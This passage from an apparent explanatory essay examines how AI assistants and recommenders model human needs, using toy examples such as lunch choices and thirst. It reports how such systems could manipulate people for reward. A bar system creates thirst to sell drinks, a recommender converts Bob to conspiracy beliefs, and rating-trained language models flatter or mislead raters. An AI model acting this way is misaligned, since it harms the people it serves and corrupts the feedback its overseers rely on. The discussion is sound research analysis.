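| His last choice | B, B, B, B | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 7.5 |
| The lunch with the higher average value | A, A, A, A | 8, 5, 3.5, 2.75 | 19.25 |
| The lunch worth more that day | A, B, A, B | 8, 6, 7.5, 5.5 | 27 |

The assistant that repeats his last choice does worst because he is most tired of that lunch. The average of his past choices is a better guide, but it is based on days when he alternated between lunches, so it no longer applies once he gets A every day.

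An assistant that tracks a person's present needs perfectly but doesn't predict future ones will send him on a long drive without food if he isn't hungry yet.

An assistant that is unsure of the need also has to decide whether to act or ask. The animal that took one sip and left now has a 44% chance of a thirst of −1, a 44% chance of 1, and a 12% chance of 3. Making it take another sip would be worth 0.44 × (−8) + 0.44 × 0 + 0.12 × 8, or about −2.6. If the animal accepts only when it is still thirsty, offering the sip is worth 0.12 × 8, or about 1. The assistant should therefore offer the water unless the interruption would take away more value than the offer adds.

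A learner can also measure a need accurately and still not know how to act on it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food because she is worried about her health. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Even if the assistant knows exactly how hungry she is, it might not know which request to follow.

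### When the assistant can create the need

Suppose a bar's ordering system gets credit for each drop in the square of a customer's thirst, with no penalty for raising it. A customer has a thirst of 1. The system offers free salted nuts, which raise it to 5, and then sells two drinks that each lower it by 2. The system gets 16 + 8 = 24 in credit for the drinks, although the customer ends up as thirsty as before, and it can repeat the cycle to get more.

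Under Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward, this wouldn't increase the total reward. The nuts raise the drive from 1 to 25, a reward of −24, which cancels the credit for the drinks. With γ = 0.9 the total is about −3.1, because the discomfort comes first and the later relief is discounted. The incentive to create a need appears when the system is rewarded for relieving the need but not penalized for causing it. A system that learns from sales, ratings or thanks is in this position, since customers rarely rate the moment they became thirsty.

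Counting every change is not enough when the system can also change how people judge things. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, he values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a believer and values each later one at 100. Over three steps, a system that adds up the ratings he gives at each step gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by converting him and 30 by leaving him alone.

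Leaving him alone is better over two steps, by 20 to 0. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which the system can cause one permanent change from one reward function to another. If the new function would give a higher average rating in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't always help, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait attracts people today but makes them trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so only a system that looks ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

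Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. A system that always uses a person's original values may prevent the person from changing their mind. A system that uses the person's final values has an incentive to change them, and they note that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering or misleading them. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of values the person might come to have. In many of their examples, the only option that meets this condition is doing nothing.

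Including Bob's state of mind in the state gives one fixed reward, but it doesn't settle whether the system should judge the conversion by his values before or after it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a second story that has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but not Bob, so the numbers alone can't determine what the system should do.

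Ordinary hunger is usually easier to deal with. A woman can agree, both before and after breakfast, that an assistant should serve her breakfast when she is hungry and not when she is full. Bob before and after his conversion can't agree on any plan. As a rough test, an assistant could ask people in different states what they would want it to do in each state. If a person's answers match, it can safely follow the need. Alice's answers don't match, so even her hunger raises the harder question of which answer to follow.

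How far a system can push people depends on how their preferences respond to experience. In Agarwal and Brown's model, a recommender shows a short menu at each step, the person picks one item, and older choices gradually fade from memory. When familiarity increases liking, within certain limits, the recommender can learn to do almost as well as if it could choose nearly any long-run mix of items for the person. Satiation would make this harder, but it would also let the recommender influence people by withholding something until they want it badly.

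### Does the need have to have a name?

Some researchers would skip the theory of needs and train a flexible model to predict the next action from everything that came before. If the records contain enough meals, the model will learn that people rarely eat twice in an hour, even though it has no variable for hunger. This approach avoids the risk of assuming the wrong law of hunger.

Kumar (2019), in *Belief dynamics extraction*, models behavior using hidden states but no reward, so nobody has to specify what the animal wants. The animal's actions affect how the hidden states change, and the time between observations can follow almost any pattern. When Kumar applied the model to a simulated agent looking for food, the hidden states corresponded to the agent's beliefs. Kumar also used it to identify periods in a monkey's behavior that looked like expectant waiting.

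A learner can imitate an expert without knowing the true reward. Rawat and Rust describe a result by Abbeel and Ng for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as eating or resting. A learner that matches the expert's discounted total for each feature will get as much reward as the expert, even if it never finds the right weights. There is a strong case for using a flexible model to predict or copy behavior in familiar conditions.

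A flexible model that predicts behavior from past records, without a variable for hunger, is less reliable for an assistant, because the assistant changes the conditions under which the records were collected. Suppose the model has learned from thousands of days on which people went to the kitchen to eat, and a robot then brings a woman lunch at her desk. Since the model has no record of her going to the kitchen, it predicts that she is about to go, and the robot brings her a second lunch. A model with a hunger variable would lower it after any meal, as long as the delivery was recorded. The flexible model could learn this too from records that include deliveries, but only after the robot had delivered some unwanted lunches.

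A prediction also doesn't show whether an action is good for someone. A flexible model may correctly predict that a customer will buy two drinks after eating salted nuts. To recognize that the customer is no better off, the system needs some measure of how thirsty the customer was before eating the nuts.
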